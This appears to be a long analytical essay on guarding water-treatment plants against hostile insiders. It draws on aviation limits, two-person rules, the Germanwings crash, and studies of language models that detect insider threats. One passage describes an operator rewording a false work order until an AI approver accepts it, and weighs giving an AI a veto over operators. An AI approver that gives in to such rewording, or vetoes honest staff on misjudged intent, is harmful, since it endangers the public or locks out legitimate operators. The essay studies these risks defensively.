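When everything is working, an Airbus flies under "normal law", which sets hard limits. A pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets the strongest manoeuvre those limits allow. According to Marginal Revolution's *More on the difference between Airbus and Boeing control systems* (2013), the main advantage is that in an emergency the pilot can pull as hard as possible without breaking the aircraft. The pilot doesn't have to judge the safe maximum while frightened and short of time. Flight Deck Friend's *Airbus vs Boeing Differences in Design Philosophy* links the decision to set hard limits with the large share of airline accidents that involve human error.

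Boeing chose soft limits for its fly-by-wire aircraft, beginning with the 777. Airways explains that as the pilot approaches the aircraft's flight limits, the controls become harder to move and warnings sound, but the pilot can exceed the limits by pushing harder. The argument for this design is that engineers cannot foresee every emergency. Aircraft usually have some strength beyond the official limit, and a pilot about to hit a mountain may need it.

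Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (1999) reported that many pilots wanted to be able to exceed 2.5 times the force of gravity (2.5 g). Ron Rogers, an A320 captain at the Air Line Pilots Association, pointed out that hitting the ground does more structural damage than exceeding the load limit. Supporters of soft limits cited a China Airlines 747SP that fell out of control over the Pacific in 1985. Its crew pulled well over 2.5 g and saved the aircraft.

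That case shows that the extra margin can matter, but hard limits would not necessarily have doomed the flight. Airbus' system also restricts pitch and bank, and might have prevented the dive from developing. Marginal Revolution adds that most crashes happen well inside the envelope, often when a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. Neither kind of limit prevents such crashes, so comparing the two makers' overall accident rates would reveal little about which kind is better.

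In a plant, the choice between a hard and a soft limit should depend on whether anyone could ever have a good reason to exceed it. No emergency calls for drinking water with 11,100 parts per million of lye, so a hard limit there has no downside. But during a large fire, an operator might rightly sacrifice a pump to keep water flowing, and a soft limit on the pump's temperature would allow that. Soft limits mainly protect against mistakes, because an attacker will just confirm the command when a prompt appears, even if the same prompt may stop a tired operator.

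Airbus also had to decide what happens when the computers lose reliable information. *Safety beyond standard* (Airbus, 2023) explains that after a malfunction, protection drops from normal law to "alternate law", and the pilot has to keep the aircraft's limits in mind. Since 2020 the company has made more alerts and protections available in alternate law, but the pilot still gains authority as the automation becomes less reliable. The Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which software acted on false sensor readings, show the danger of letting automation keep authority when its information is wrong. An intent gate could easily make the same mistake, because failing sensors and an abnormal process make an operator's actions look stranger just when the operator most needs control.

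People also need to know where the limits are. An Airbus sidestick gives the pilot no force feedback, so *Design of a Haptic Feedback System for Flight Envelope Protection* (Van Baelen, Ellerbroek and colleagues, 2018) presents a stick that uses force to show how close the aircraft is to the edge of its flight envelope. A plant could similarly show the permitted range beside each setpoint and explain any refusal.

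### Where command limits fail

A series of permitted commands can cause harm. If a system checks only that each change is no larger than 10%, a person can raise a dose from 100 to more than 11,100 parts per million in 50 steps. Capping the dose at 200 parts per million stops this at the eighth step, so the plant needs to limit the dose itself as well as each change.

Combinations of equipment are harder to cover. Twenty devices that are either on or off have more than a million possible combinations, too many for engineers to examine individually, so they write interlocks for the dangerous ones they can foresee. It is better to specify the result the plant must avoid. The former employee at Post Rock, for example, shut down processes that affected disinfection. Stopping equipment is an ordinary command, and a limit on the maximum dose would not have prevented it. A rule that no water may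 leave without enough disinfectant would cover that shutdown, as well as a broken pump or an empty tank. But such rules depend on knowing how commands affect the process, and CISA warns in its guide that this kind of monitoring requires a sophisticated understanding of the plant.

Limits also get in the way of legitimate work. A technician may need to bypass the automatic controls and run a dosing pump by hand to test it. In April 2007, two workers in Spencer, Massachusetts, forgot to switch a lye feed from manual back to automatic, according to Jones's *Silent Attack* (2007). Residents noticed burns and skin irritation after showering, according to CBS News' *Lye In Water Blamed For Burns, Rashes*. WBUR's *Spencer Water OK to Drink* (2007) reported that nearly 100 people received treatment.

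Something similar seems to have happened in Utah. A worker reported that staff had left a fluoride pump in manual mode after replacing a controller in December 2018. The following February, the pump began feeding fluoride into the water system, and the plant had no alarm to signal that it had started.

An intent gate would probably have approved these bypasses, since the workers had good reasons for them. The danger came from leaving them in place, so Massachusetts now requires a timer or spring-loaded switch that ends manual dosing within an hour. This limits the harm from forgetfulness and gives a hostile insider less time to exploit the bypass.

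The case for overriding a limit is stronger in an emergency, because stopping a process can itself be dangerous. The Durham County health department warns that falling pressure in a water network can draw contamination into the pipes. A pH alarm that shuts down the only source of water might therefore replace one hazard with another, particularly if the sensor is faulty. Somebody must be able to restart the flow, but whoever has that power could misuse it.

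The protective equipment may break. At a treatment plant in Oxford, Massachusetts, a valve malfunctioned and about eight gallons of undiluted potassium hydroxide flowed into a pipe. The pH probe that should have raised the alarm and stopped the pumps also malfunctioned. The pH reached 11 at one location, according to WaterWorld's *Mass. penalizes Aquarion Water Company for drinking water violation* (2022). Regular testing and a second probe are the obvious remedies.

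Attackers can also target the safety system. In 2017, hackers put malware called Triton on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. It could have stopped those controllers from shutting the plant down in an emergency. Instead, errors in the malware caused a fault that triggered two automatic emergency shutdowns, according to an indictment described in the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. The investigation that followed uncovered the malware. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), a Russian government research institute was behind the attack, and sophisticated attackers are likely to keep targeting such systems.

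The plant was lucky that the attackers made mistakes, so its escape is weak evidence that safety systems can resist a competent attack. Its escape also shows the value of equipment that shuts down when it detects a fault in itself. The FBI recommends keeping safety systems on isolated networks, locking their controllers in cabinets and displaying an alarm whenever a physical key is in the position that allows reprogramming. CISA's guide suggests shutting down a plant after discovering that its safety network has been compromised, accepting a financial loss to avoid injuries.

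An intent gate would not have been a good substitute for these measures. The attackers were corrupting equipment, so judging the operators in the control room would have revealed nothing about the attack. The gate would also be another piece of software to attack. Someone who gained control of it could lock out honest staff, which they could not do with a fixed cap on a chemical dose.

### What is left for an intent gate

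Even with good limits, a hostile operator can do harm in three main ways. The operator can stay within the permitted range and still slowly wear out equipment or choose the worst allowable dose for the conditions. They can also combine permitted commands in a way the designers didn't foresee. The most serious risk is that they can change or bypass the limits, a power some engineers and supervisors must have.

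The case for judging operators' intent is weakest for harm they can do within the permitted range. Each improvement in the limits reduces the damage a malicious command can do, and so the damage an intent gate could prevent, but wrongly refusing an honest operator still does about as much harm as before. In a plant with tight limits, the gate's mistakes could easily do more harm than it prevents by stopping the occasional saboteur.

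Withholding control from distrusted operators is more useful, at least in theory, against dangerous combinations of commands that nobody foresaw. Evidence that an operator was planning sabotage might provide a warning before engineers recognised the danger in the commands. But if the commands look harmless, the evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as messages or earlier conduct. Once somebody understands why a combination is dangerous, a new interlock can block it for every operator.

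Motives matter most when someone asks to change a limit, because the same request can be routine maintenance or preparation for an attack. Without judging the requester's motives, a plant can first check whether there is a work order, whether the equipment is out of service and whether the bypass will expire. An insider who has arranged all three could still deceive the system. However, requests to disable a safeguard such as a pH shutdown should be rare enough for a colleague to examine each one, which would be impractical for routine setpoint changes.

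## Two-person rules

Suppose an engineer at a water plant asks to disable the pH shutdown for an hour. Under a two-person rule, the shutdown stays on until a second authorised person agrees. The same rule applies to every engineer, so nobody needs to estimate *p*, the probability that this engineer intends harm. A saboteur would have to recruit or deceive a colleague.

The colleague may still refuse because they distrust the engineer's motives, but that refusal stops only one action. The engineer can still run the rest of the plant and take the request to a supervisor.

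A plant can apply the rule in two ways. With dual approval, the system holds a command until both people approve it. With two-person presence, either can act alone, but the other is close enough to notice and intervene. Presence slows the work less, but it offers little protection when harm happens faster than the second person can react.

### Nuclear weapons

The US military combines two-person control with other safeguards. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) defines "use control" as the measures that allow authorised use of nuclear weapons and prevent or delay unauthorised use. US Air Force doctrine gives three examples: permissive action links (locks that block arming or firing until someone enters an authorised code), programmes that monitor personnel reliability, and the two-person concept. Under that concept, nobody works alone with a weapon, and each person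 must know the task well enough to recognise a wrong step by the other.

Two crew members who conspire can get around the two-person concept, but they still need the lock's code, which somebody higher up controls. Of the three measures, only the reliability programme involves assessing the person. Commanders and medical staff do this in advance and can take someone off nuclear duties, much as a plant's managers can take a distrusted operator off shift.

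A water treatment plant can copy only part of this system. In peacetime, a nuclear weapon that stays locked for an extra hour does little harm, so its designers can tolerate many wrongful refusals. A treatment plant has to keep running, and a refused command may have been needed to keep the water safe.

### Dual approval in industry

ISA's standard for control system components requires components to support dual approval for actions that can seriously affect the industrial process. Its example is changing a setpoint in a critical process. The requirement applies only at security level 4, the highest, so at lower levels the standard lets one authorised operator make the same change alone.

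ISA advises against dual approval where people must respond immediately to protect health, safety or the environment, as in an emergency shutdown. A hostile insider could therefore trigger a shutdown alone. In many chemical plants that would be expensive but fairly safe. It is more serious at a waterworks, where stopping the wrong process can leave water undisinfected, as the Post Rock case showed.

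The two approvals also have to come from two people, and one person can supply both if operators share passwords. ISA includes approvals among the actions a system should be able to trace to a particular user, which helps only if each user has a separate account.

Some control software has no dual approval. WinCC OA is widely used for supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), which means monitoring and controlling equipment across a site. Its own compliance table marks both dual approval and supervisor override as "Fail". For one other requirement, the table includes a note that the surrounding system can supply what the package lacks, but it has no such note for these two. A plant could still require a phone call and a second signature on paper, but the software would carry out the command without them.

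### The value of a second signature

Suppose that one authorised person in 10,000 is hostile, and that one person's hostility doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that both members of a pair are hostile is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million. But the plant now needs two people to be available. If each is unavailable 1% of the time, both are available 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01% of the time, so the rule blocks the action about 2% of the time, compared with 1% when only one person is needed.

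On these numbers, requiring a second signature makes the dangerous case 10,000 times rarer and only doubles the blockages. But absences tend to coincide when they matter most. A storm that changes the raw water can also close the road to the plant, and a small waterworks may have only one person on site at night.

The figure of 1 in 100 million is also far too optimistic, because it assumes that an honest colleague never approves a harmful request. Let *h* be the chance that the requester is hostile and *r* the chance that an honest colleague approves a harmful request anyway. If the colleague is hostile with the same probability *h*, the chance that the requester is hostile and gets approval is *h* × (*h* + (1 − *h*) × *r*). With *h* at 1 in 10,000, the results are:

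| Chance that an honest colleague approves a harmful request (*r*) | Chance of a hostile request that gets approval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 9 million |
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 2 | About 1 in 20,000 |

Once *r* is more than tiny, it almost entirely determines the result. Deference raises *r*, since a junior operator may sign whatever the chief engineer asks for. Routine raises it too, because someone who has approved 500 harmless requests will probably only glance at the next one. A plant that requires two signatures for everything may therefore get less protection than one that requires them only for a few dangerous actions.

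Collusion also undermines the calculation, because hostile people are not scattered at random. Two colleagues may share a grievance, or the same outside group may recruit both. If one in 100 hostile insiders can find an accomplice, the chance of a hostile pair is already 1 in a million, even if every honest colleague checks perfectly.

Letting more people approve requests helps cover absences. If any one of three colleagues can sign, and each is away 1% of the time independently, all three are away only one time in a million. But a hostile requester can then choose the colleague who never asks questions. The software could prevent this by picking the approver itself.

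### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, a co-pilot alone in the cockpit of an Airbus A320 flew it into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The *Final Report* (2016) by the BEA, the French air accident investigators, shows how a cockpit lock meant to keep intruders out also let him keep everyone else out.

The plane was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. At about 10:30 a.m. local time, at 38,000 feet, the captain told the co-pilot he was leaving the cockpit. Less than half a minute after the door closed, the selected altitude dropped to 100 feet, the lowest value the autopilot accepts, and the plane began to descend. About four minutes after the captain left, the buzzer for requesting access to the cockpit sounded. Over the next several minutes, the recorder picked up four calls from the cabin, knocking, a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened, and violent blows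 on the door. Controllers in Marseille called 11 times. The co-pilot, whose breathing is audible almost to the end, answered none of them. The plane hit the ground about ten minutes after the descent began.

Regulators had required reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On this aircraft, entering a code on the keypad outside sounded a buzzer, and the pilot inside could unlock the door, leave it locked or move a switch to LOCK. Choosing LOCK disabled the keypad for five minutes, and the pilot could repeat it. The crew also had an emergency code in case the pilots were unconscious. It sounded the buzzer for 15 seconds and then unlocked the door for five seconds, unless somebody inside chose LOCK.

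These rules work well when hijackers try to enter or a pilot is unconscious, but they let a hostile pilot in the cockpit keep everyone else out. The captain was entitled to be in the cockpit, but the lock gave him no way to prove it. The BEA concluded that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides."

Nobody at the airline knew that the co-pilot was dangerous. A doctor had diagnosed a possible psychosis two weeks earlier and recommended hospital treatment, but neither the doctors nor the co-pilot told the aviation authorities. Pilots who had flown with him reported no concerns. On the flight to Barcelona that morning, while alone in the cockpit, he had several times selected an altitude of 100 feet and then changed it back. The plane was already descending on a controller's instructions, and French controllers' screens did not then display the altitude a pilot had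 selected.

The same kind of lock has also protected passengers from a captain. In a 2012 incident that the BEA describes, a captain on a US flight began behaving erratically, left the cockpit and tried to get back in with his code. The first officer told passengers over the public address system to restrain him, and landed safely in Amarillo, Texas. This captain and the Germanwings captain were both authorised to enter. Only the first officer in 2012 had good reason to keep his captain out, but the lock had no way to detect that.

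### The two-person cockpit rule

Three days after the crash, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2015), recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or take an equivalent measure. When one pilot left, a flight attendant would usually come in. According to the BEA, the attendant could open the door in an emergency, and their presence might interrupt a suicidal pilot's narrow train of thought.

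Fortune (2016) reported that the BEA still declined to endorse the recommendation because a second person had failed to prevent earlier crashes. In 1982, a Japan Airlines captain pushed a DC-8's nose down moments before landing, and the co-pilot could not pull it up against him. In 1994, a Royal Air Maroc co-pilot in the cockpit could not stop the captain from deliberately flying into the ground. In 1999, an EgyptAir captain returned to the cockpit to find the plane diving and pulled up while the relief co-pilot kept pushing down. Investigators could not establish why the co-pilot did this.

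In all three cases, the second person could react only after the dangerous action had begun. Dual approval would have stopped that action before it took effect, but a pilot cannot get a colleague's agreement for every movement of the controls. A plant operator usually can get agreement before changing a chemical setpoint, so these crashes are weaker evidence against dual approval in a plant than against a second person in a cockpit.

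Airlines and pilots also objected that the rule created new dangers. EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) covers more than 3,700 responses about the recommendation, 86% of them from individual pilots. To keep pilots from dominating the results, the agency analysed a weighted group of 268 respondents, of whom 81 judged the measure effective and appropriate, 165 disagreed, and 22 had no opinion. Respondents worried about security, distraction, and the workload and stress on cabin crew. These were opinions, many from people the rule was meant to monitor, and EASA warned that the sample might not represent the industry. A task force chaired by the agency had found no reported incidents caused by cabin crew in the cockpit.

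EASA nevertheless relaxed its advice in July 2016 and let airlines decide after assessing the risks. Swiss International Air Lines dropped the rule in May 2017, in coordination with the rest of the Lufthansa Group. 50SKYSHADES's *SWISS* reports that the airline had found no gain in safety and noted that the rule made crews open the cockpit door more often and for longer. Australia's regulator followed in 2018. Flight Safety Foundation's *CASA Tells Airlines to Decide Future of “Two in the Cockpit” Practice* describes the Australian airlines' concerns, including that attendants might touch switches by accident, spend less time in the cabin, and overreact to a pilot's actions because they did not understand how the aircraft worked.

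The Australian assessments found that a second person might help if the remaining pilot fell ill, but that the other risks outweighed this benefit. In February 2024, a Lufthansa co-pilot had a seizure moments after the captain left the cockpit of an Airbus A321 carrying 205 people, according to *Single Pilot Operations?*, an article from Malta's accident investigators, BAAI. The Express Tribune's *Lufthansa flight left pilotless for 10 minutes* (2025) reports that the plane flew for nearly ten minutes with no active pilot, and that the captain used the emergency code after several failed attempts to get in.

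In May 2026, EASA went back to recommending two people in the cockpit. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) gives incapacitation as the main reason. It adds that experience in countries such as the United States, China and Japan, and at European airlines that kept the rule voluntarily, had not shown new risks that outweighed the benefit. The recommendation is not binding, and a national authority may accept another equally safe arrangement. The newer position seems better supported because it rests on years of operating experience, while the case for relaxing the rule relied mostly on predicted problems.

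A second person can also become the attacker's first target. On 30 September 2026, a flydubai co-pilot allegedly stabbed the captain in the cockpit on a flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv with 174 people on board. Passengers intervened and the plane landed safely in Saudi Arabia, as Metz, Yamat and Marcelo reported in *In-flight attack on FlyDubai pilot puts aviation security measures under fresh scrutiny* (2026). Sources quoted in CBS News' *FlyDubai co-pilot planned to crash plane into airport* (2026) said the co-pilot had planned the attack for months. According to a passenger's account relayed in The Levant Files' *Flydubai Cockpit Crisis* (2026), the wounded captain opened the door. If so, the passengers could help because someone in the cockpit wanted to let them in, unlike on the Germanwings flight.

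### An AI controller as the second person

A small waterworks with one operator on the night shift can't have two people approve a command without waking someone up. An AI controller would be running all night, so it is tempting to use it as the second approver.

Aviation offers some evidence on replacing a second person with a machine. EASA commissioned research on flying large airliners with one pilot at the controls, either for the whole flight or only while cruising. The resulting report, published in June 2025, concluded that safety equivalent to that of normal crews "can currently not be demonstrated", even for the cruise-only version, according to African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* lists the loss of cross-checking, fatigue and incapacitation among the risks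 that existing cockpit technology could not adequately reduce. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) notes that the conclusion took current cockpit designs as its reference, so new technology might change it. The finding also does not rule out an AI approver in a plant, because checking a chemical setpoint is a much narrower job than that of a second pilot, who must be able to fly the plane.

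An AI approver would not go on leave or share a grievance with the operator. But a hostile operator could write a false work order and keep rewording it until the AI accepted it, whereas a human colleague would probably become suspicious after the second attempt. If many plants used the same model, a trick that worked at one might work at all of them. The approver would also have to be separate from any AI that issues commands, or the plant would be counting one system's judgement twice.

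The plant must also decide whether the AI can veto a command outright or only call in another human, who then approves or refuses it.

| What happens | AI can only call in a human | AI has a final veto |
|---|---|---|
| It objects to a harmful command | A colleague decides, and may wrongly approve it | The command stops |
| It objects to an honest command | The operator waits for a colleague | The operator cannot carry out the command |
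| It misses a harmful command | The command goes ahead | The command goes ahead |
| An attacker takes control of it | The attacker can suppress calls or cause delays | The attacker can also block honest staff |

The final veto might add little protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI objects to half of all harmful commands, and that a colleague who is called in wrongly approves one harmful command in ten. With the call-in design, 55% of harmful commands get through (the 50% that the AI misses, plus a tenth of the other 50%), compared with 50% with a final veto.

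The difference for honest operators is much larger. Suppose the AI wrongly objects to one honest command in 100, and the colleague is unavailable 1% of the time but otherwise clears the mistake. The call-in design then blocks one honest command in 10,000 and delays the others that the AI wrongly objected to, while the final veto blocks one in 100. Both designs would block more honest commands in a storm or at night, when colleagues are harder to reach and the AI is more likely to misread what the operator is doing.

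On the same assumptions, a colleague who checks every request would let through only 10% of harmful commands, fewer than either design would. The plant should therefore always require a second human for rare and dangerous requests, such as disabling a pH shutdown, whatever the AI concludes. The call-in design is better suited to routine setpoint changes, which are too frequent for a colleague to check each one and would otherwise usually involve no second person.

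EASA lets an attendant who is the second person in the cockpit operate the door and raise the alarm, but not sit in a pilot's seat or interfere with the controls. An AI that can only call in a human is similarly limited, because it can get help but can't take over. If an AI instead has a final veto that depends on whether it trusts the operator, the designers have built an intent gate, even if they call it dual approval.

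How suspicious the AI should be before it calls anyone depends on how harmful a delay would be compared with the harm it might prevent. The plant also needs a rule for when nobody answers. The A320's emergency code opens the cockpit door after 15 seconds unless someone inside refuses, because the pilot may be unconscious. In a plant, an emergency shutdown should go ahead without waiting for an answer, in line with ISA's exception. A request to switch off a safeguard can usually wait until a colleague arrives.

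## How intent is inferred and how often the inference is right

An AI system that refuses an operator's command, or asks a colleague to check it, needs an estimate of what the operator intends. Designers usually base that estimate on evidence of how far the operator can be trusted and how unusual their behaviour is, though neither is the same as intent.

### Intent, trustworthiness and anomaly

Intent is what a person means to bring about by a particular act. Trustworthiness is how much others can rely on someone not to misuse their access, over time and across situations. An anomaly is an event that is improbable under a model of past behaviour. Someone with 20 years of reliable service can form a hostile intent in an afternoon and carry it out without doing anything anomalous.

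Suppose an operator at a water plant switches off the pH shutdown at 2 a.m. and raises the lye setpoint from 100 to 180 parts per million. At least four explanations could account for these actions.

| Explanation | What the operator is trying to do | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Malice | Harm the customers | Messages or earlier conduct, if there are any |
| Error | Adjust another tank, having opened the wrong screen | Asking the operator |
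| Coercion | Protect a relative whom somebody is threatening | A private conversation |
| Emergency | Treat acidic water that a faulty probe is misreading | Testing the water by hand |

The command log would be identical in all four cases, and so would any anomaly score computed from it. Coercion also makes intent hard to define, because a coerced operator fully intends the command but doesn't want the harm. A gate that protects the public should probably stop that command, but it would be incorrect to label the operator malicious.

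Bayes' rule shows how far an anomaly can count as evidence of intent:

Odds of hostility after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if hostile) ÷ P(evidence if honest)

An anomaly detector mostly estimates the last term, which is how rarely honest operators act this way. Suppose honest operators switch off the shutdown and raise the dose on one shift in 1,000, and hostile operators do so on one shift in 100. Seeing this happen then multiplies the odds of hostility by ten. But if hostile operators prefer quieter methods and also do it on only one shift in 1,000, the event is just as anomalous but doesn't change the odds.

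### How nuclear plants judge their staff

US law requires nuclear power plants to have "high assurance" that the people who run them are trustworthy and reliable enough not to pose an unreasonable risk, including a risk of sabotage. The rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, covers anyone who may enter protected areas unescorted and anyone who could affect safety electronically, even from off site. The plant judges each person in advance, without reference to any one command.

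Before granting access, the plant gets the applicant's consent, confirms their identity and examines their criminal record, credit history and up to three years of employment. It also asks people outside the family about the applicant's character. The applicant takes a standardised psychological test, and a psychologist or psychiatrist interviews anyone whose scores raise concern, as well as everyone in the most critical jobs. Reactor operators have new criminal and credit checks every three years and a psychological reassessment every five.

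Between those checks, the plant relies on colleagues. Everyone in the programme is trained to recognise worrying behaviour, takes a refresher about once a year and must report what they see. A supervisor also reviews each person annually. Reports go to a reviewing official, who must withdraw or end a person's access during the investigation if there is reason to question that person's trustworthiness.

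A nuclear plant can therefore exclude an operator on suspicion well short of proof. That is a precedent for an intent gate, but it comes with protections. When a plant denies access or ends it unfavourably, it must explain the grounds, let the person supply more information and offer an impartial internal review on request. The exclusion continues during the review. An intent gate that excluded operators without giving reasons or offering a review would be harsher than nuclear industry practice.

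The rule doesn't define "high assurance" numerically, and the true error rate would be hard to measure. When a plant turns someone away, its staff almost never learn whether that person would have done harm. Screening can also miss people who hide their state of mind, as the Germanwings co-pilot did from the pilots who flew with him. A mistaken denial at one plant also bars the person from other nuclear plants, even under escort, until they have gone through the full initial process again.

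### The polygraph calculation

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) assesses how well polygraph tests can find a few traitors among a large, mostly innocent staff. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. From 57 studies, the council's committee found that the test could distinguish lies from truth about a specific incident well above chance, though far from perfectly. The committee expected lower accuracy in staff screening, where the questions are general and even an honest person may be unsure of the right answer.

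The committee then imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and assumed a more accurate test than the evidence supported.

| Setting of the test | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal staff flagged | Spies among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | About 1 in 200 |
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 | About 1 in 20 |

With the strict setting, the polygraph classifies more than 99.5% of the staff correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. With the sensitive setting, an employer has to investigate about 1,600 people or "stall or sacrifice the careers" of many loyal employees, as a National Research Council committee wrote in its chapter on the uses of the test. The committee advised that a failed polygraph should only trigger a detailed investigation and never be the basis for action against an employee. Doctors also screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but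 they usually have a better test for the patients who come up positive. The committee found no such follow-up for the polygraph.

The fear of being judged a liar affects the body in much the same way as lying does, so an anxious honest person can fail a polygraph test. The committee cited evidence that truthful people may show the responses expected of liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already believe them guilty. A trained spy might also be able to suppress those responses. Software that infers hostility from odd behaviour can likewise misjudge harmless operators and miss hostile ones who act normally.

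Kim, Kim and Yim (2020) tried to measure intent more directly in *An Investigation of Insider Threat Mitigation Based on EEG Signal Classification*. They recorded brain signals from 25 healthy volunteers and trained software to recognise malicious intention in scenarios where someone is forced to become an insider threat at a nuclear facility, and to distinguish those scenarios from everyday conflicts. However, the volunteers weren't planning sabotage, so the software may have learned to recognise a reaction to the story. Operators would also have to wear electrodes at work.

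### Software that looks for insiders

Most detection software uses the records people leave in computer systems. The simplest kind applies the learned baselines described earlier to individual users. It compares their logins, file use and copying with their own past activity or with that of colleagues in similar jobs, and produces an anomaly score.

A classifier learns from labelled examples of innocent and malicious activity, so it can estimate both probabilities in Bayes' rule. But realistic examples of malice are rare, and employers are reluctant to share their internal records.

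Language models can also analyze what people write. In *DMFI* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), one model scores the text of emails and web pages, while another scores a plain-language summary of when the user acted during the session, on which device, what they did and to which file or site. A small neural network combines the scores and flags the session if the result is 0.5 or higher. Kong and colleagues explain that the summary omits "why" because including it would require outside context or reasoning about intent. In their worked example, the software flags a user who logged in at night, connected a device and visited WikiLeaks, where the logged text included the words "spy bait bait distort evade". That session does look suspicious, but the system flagged it by matching a pattern, without working out what the user wanted.

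*Insight-LLM* (2025) also combines several views of each user's activity. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) took a simpler approach, using two general-purpose language models to look for four threats among 385 synthetic log entries. The closest test to an intent gate is *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026), which gave ten language models 51 days of records from a simulated company, including chat messages, logins and phone calls. Each model picked out employees with at least two suspicious signals in a week, then studied their full records and judged each employee innocent, suspicious or a likely threat.

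| Study | Test data | Threats detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | CERT r4.2, a synthetic office dataset | 92.9% of malicious sessions | 0.9% of innocent sessions |
| *Insight-LLM* | CERT r4.2 | 96.8% | 4.8% |
| *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* | 385 synthetic log entries | 4 of 4, for both models | Just over 10% for the worse model |
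| Flynt | Simulated company | Both deliberate insiders, for all ten models | 2.1% to 81.3% of innocent staff, depending on the model |

These detection rates are high, so language models can find suspicious patterns in ordinary records. The false alarm rates are harder to compare because they count different things. In Flynt's test, a 2.1% rate means that one innocent person out of 48 was flagged over the whole calm period before the attacks began, while a 0.9% rate per session can flag the same innocent person several times a year. Overall accuracy is even less informative, because with only four threats among 385 entries, software that called every entry innocent would be 99% accurate.

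Flynt's most useful result comes from a case in which an insider named Jax phoned an employee called Chris. Seventeen minutes later, somebody logged in to Chris's account from an unfamiliar device on a home internet connection, while Chris's own phone was working normally from the office. All ten models linked the call to the login, but only Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that two incompatible sessions at once pointed to a stolen account, and cleared him. The other eight judged Chris, the victim of the attack, suspicious or a likely threat. A gate that made this mistake would lock out an honest operator during an attack.

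The two-signal rule reduces false alarms, but Flynt points out that it systematically misses someone whose only suspicious act is a single event, such as an employee who carelessly pasted a password into a work document. Flynt added a separate scan for such cases. A hostile plant operator may need only one command, so a gate that waits for a second signal could act too late. Jax also wrote deliberately neutral messages, and two models did not detect that change in tone.

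### How far to trust the test data

Much of this research depends on the CERT insider threat dataset from Carnegie Mellon University, which is synthetic. Version r4.2 contains over 32 million records of 1,000 invented employees. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) calls CERT "a real enterprise insider-threat dataset" and uses it to check a method outside the simulation where it was developed, but this was a test on a second simulation. The method reduced false alarms from about 80 a day to about six. A different method in the same comparison raised fewer than one every two days but found almost none of the insiders.

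In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked five security experts to rate the realism of 100 entries from each of several datasets on a scale from 1 to 5. The CERT dataset averaged 1.78. Records from a competition among student teams scored 4.25, and the researchers' new dataset, generated with language models, scored 4.20. The experts mainly criticized CERT for its random, meaningless text. Its daily activity patterns did look normal, so it may be more useful for testing baselines of working hours than software that reads messages.

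The researchers then trained four detectors on CERT, where they were 87% to 97% accurate, and tested them on a new dataset of their own. Three of the four flagged every item, innocent or malicious. The fourth missed more than a quarter of the attacks in most tests, and about two thirds of its alarms were false. The detectors had apparently learned the peculiarities of one artificial company and little about insiders in general. The experiment shows how badly they can fail when the workplace changes, but not how they would do in a real company, because the new dataset is artificial too.

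Results also vary between studies of the same dataset. Kong and colleagues compared their system with an older detector called LAN on CERT r4.2 and reported a false alarm rate of 2.6% for LAN. *Insight-LLM* also used LAN as a baseline on CERT r4.2, but reported a rate of 12.2%. This difference is larger than most of the improvements reported for new methods, and it presumably comes from how each team selected and prepared the data.

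CERT is therefore reasonable for comparing two methods under identical conditions, but it is a poor guide to how often either would be wrong in a real workplace. It is even less useful for predicting errors in a control room because it imitates office work, with emails and files rather than setpoints and valves, as do Flynt's simulation and Yu's dataset. The methods may also have less data to learn from in a real plant, since CISA says OT logging is often minimal.

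### The case for letting AI judge intent

Valente and Zalewski (2026), in *Beyond Zero*, make the strongest practical argument for the method. They work on security at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and describe an approach that Google is developing and deploying for its corporate data. It evaluates each action by a person or an AI agent:

1. AI prepares information in advance about each person's job and current assignments, the sensitivity of each document and who normally uses it.
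2. When somebody tries to open or change something, fixed rules set a minimum level of protection.
3. A reasoning engine considers the context and likely intent, then allows the action, denies it or issues a challenge.
4. A challenge may ask the person to explain the request, touch a security key, take a selfie or get a manager's approval.
5. If the risk still looks high after a slower analysis of earlier and later activity, the system "contains" the person by revoking some or all of their access.

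The AI would decide on containment by itself in the "vast majority" of cases. Some containments end when the person passes a challenge, while others last until the security team has investigated, perhaps by interviewing the person and their manager.

The argument is partly about speed. Attackers with AI can take far more actions than a human analyst could review, and an investigation that used to take hours or days can now finish in minutes. The system also has better evidence than a log of commands alone. If a salesperson who handles accounts in the north-east opens a secret strategy document, a record of their assignments can show that they had no reason to. The system can also get new evidence easily by challenging the user. In one of Valente and Zalewski's examples, a system administrator starts looking up basic facts that anyone experienced would know, then performs a burst of risky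 operations. The system asks for a touch of the security key, which a remote thief with the password could not provide.

This is a sensible design for an office, and it answers some of the objections to anomaly detection. It takes into account why a person might need access, and if the reason is unclear, it can request more evidence before taking access away. But the paper gives no detection or false alarm rates, so readers can't tell how well the reasoning engine works in practice.

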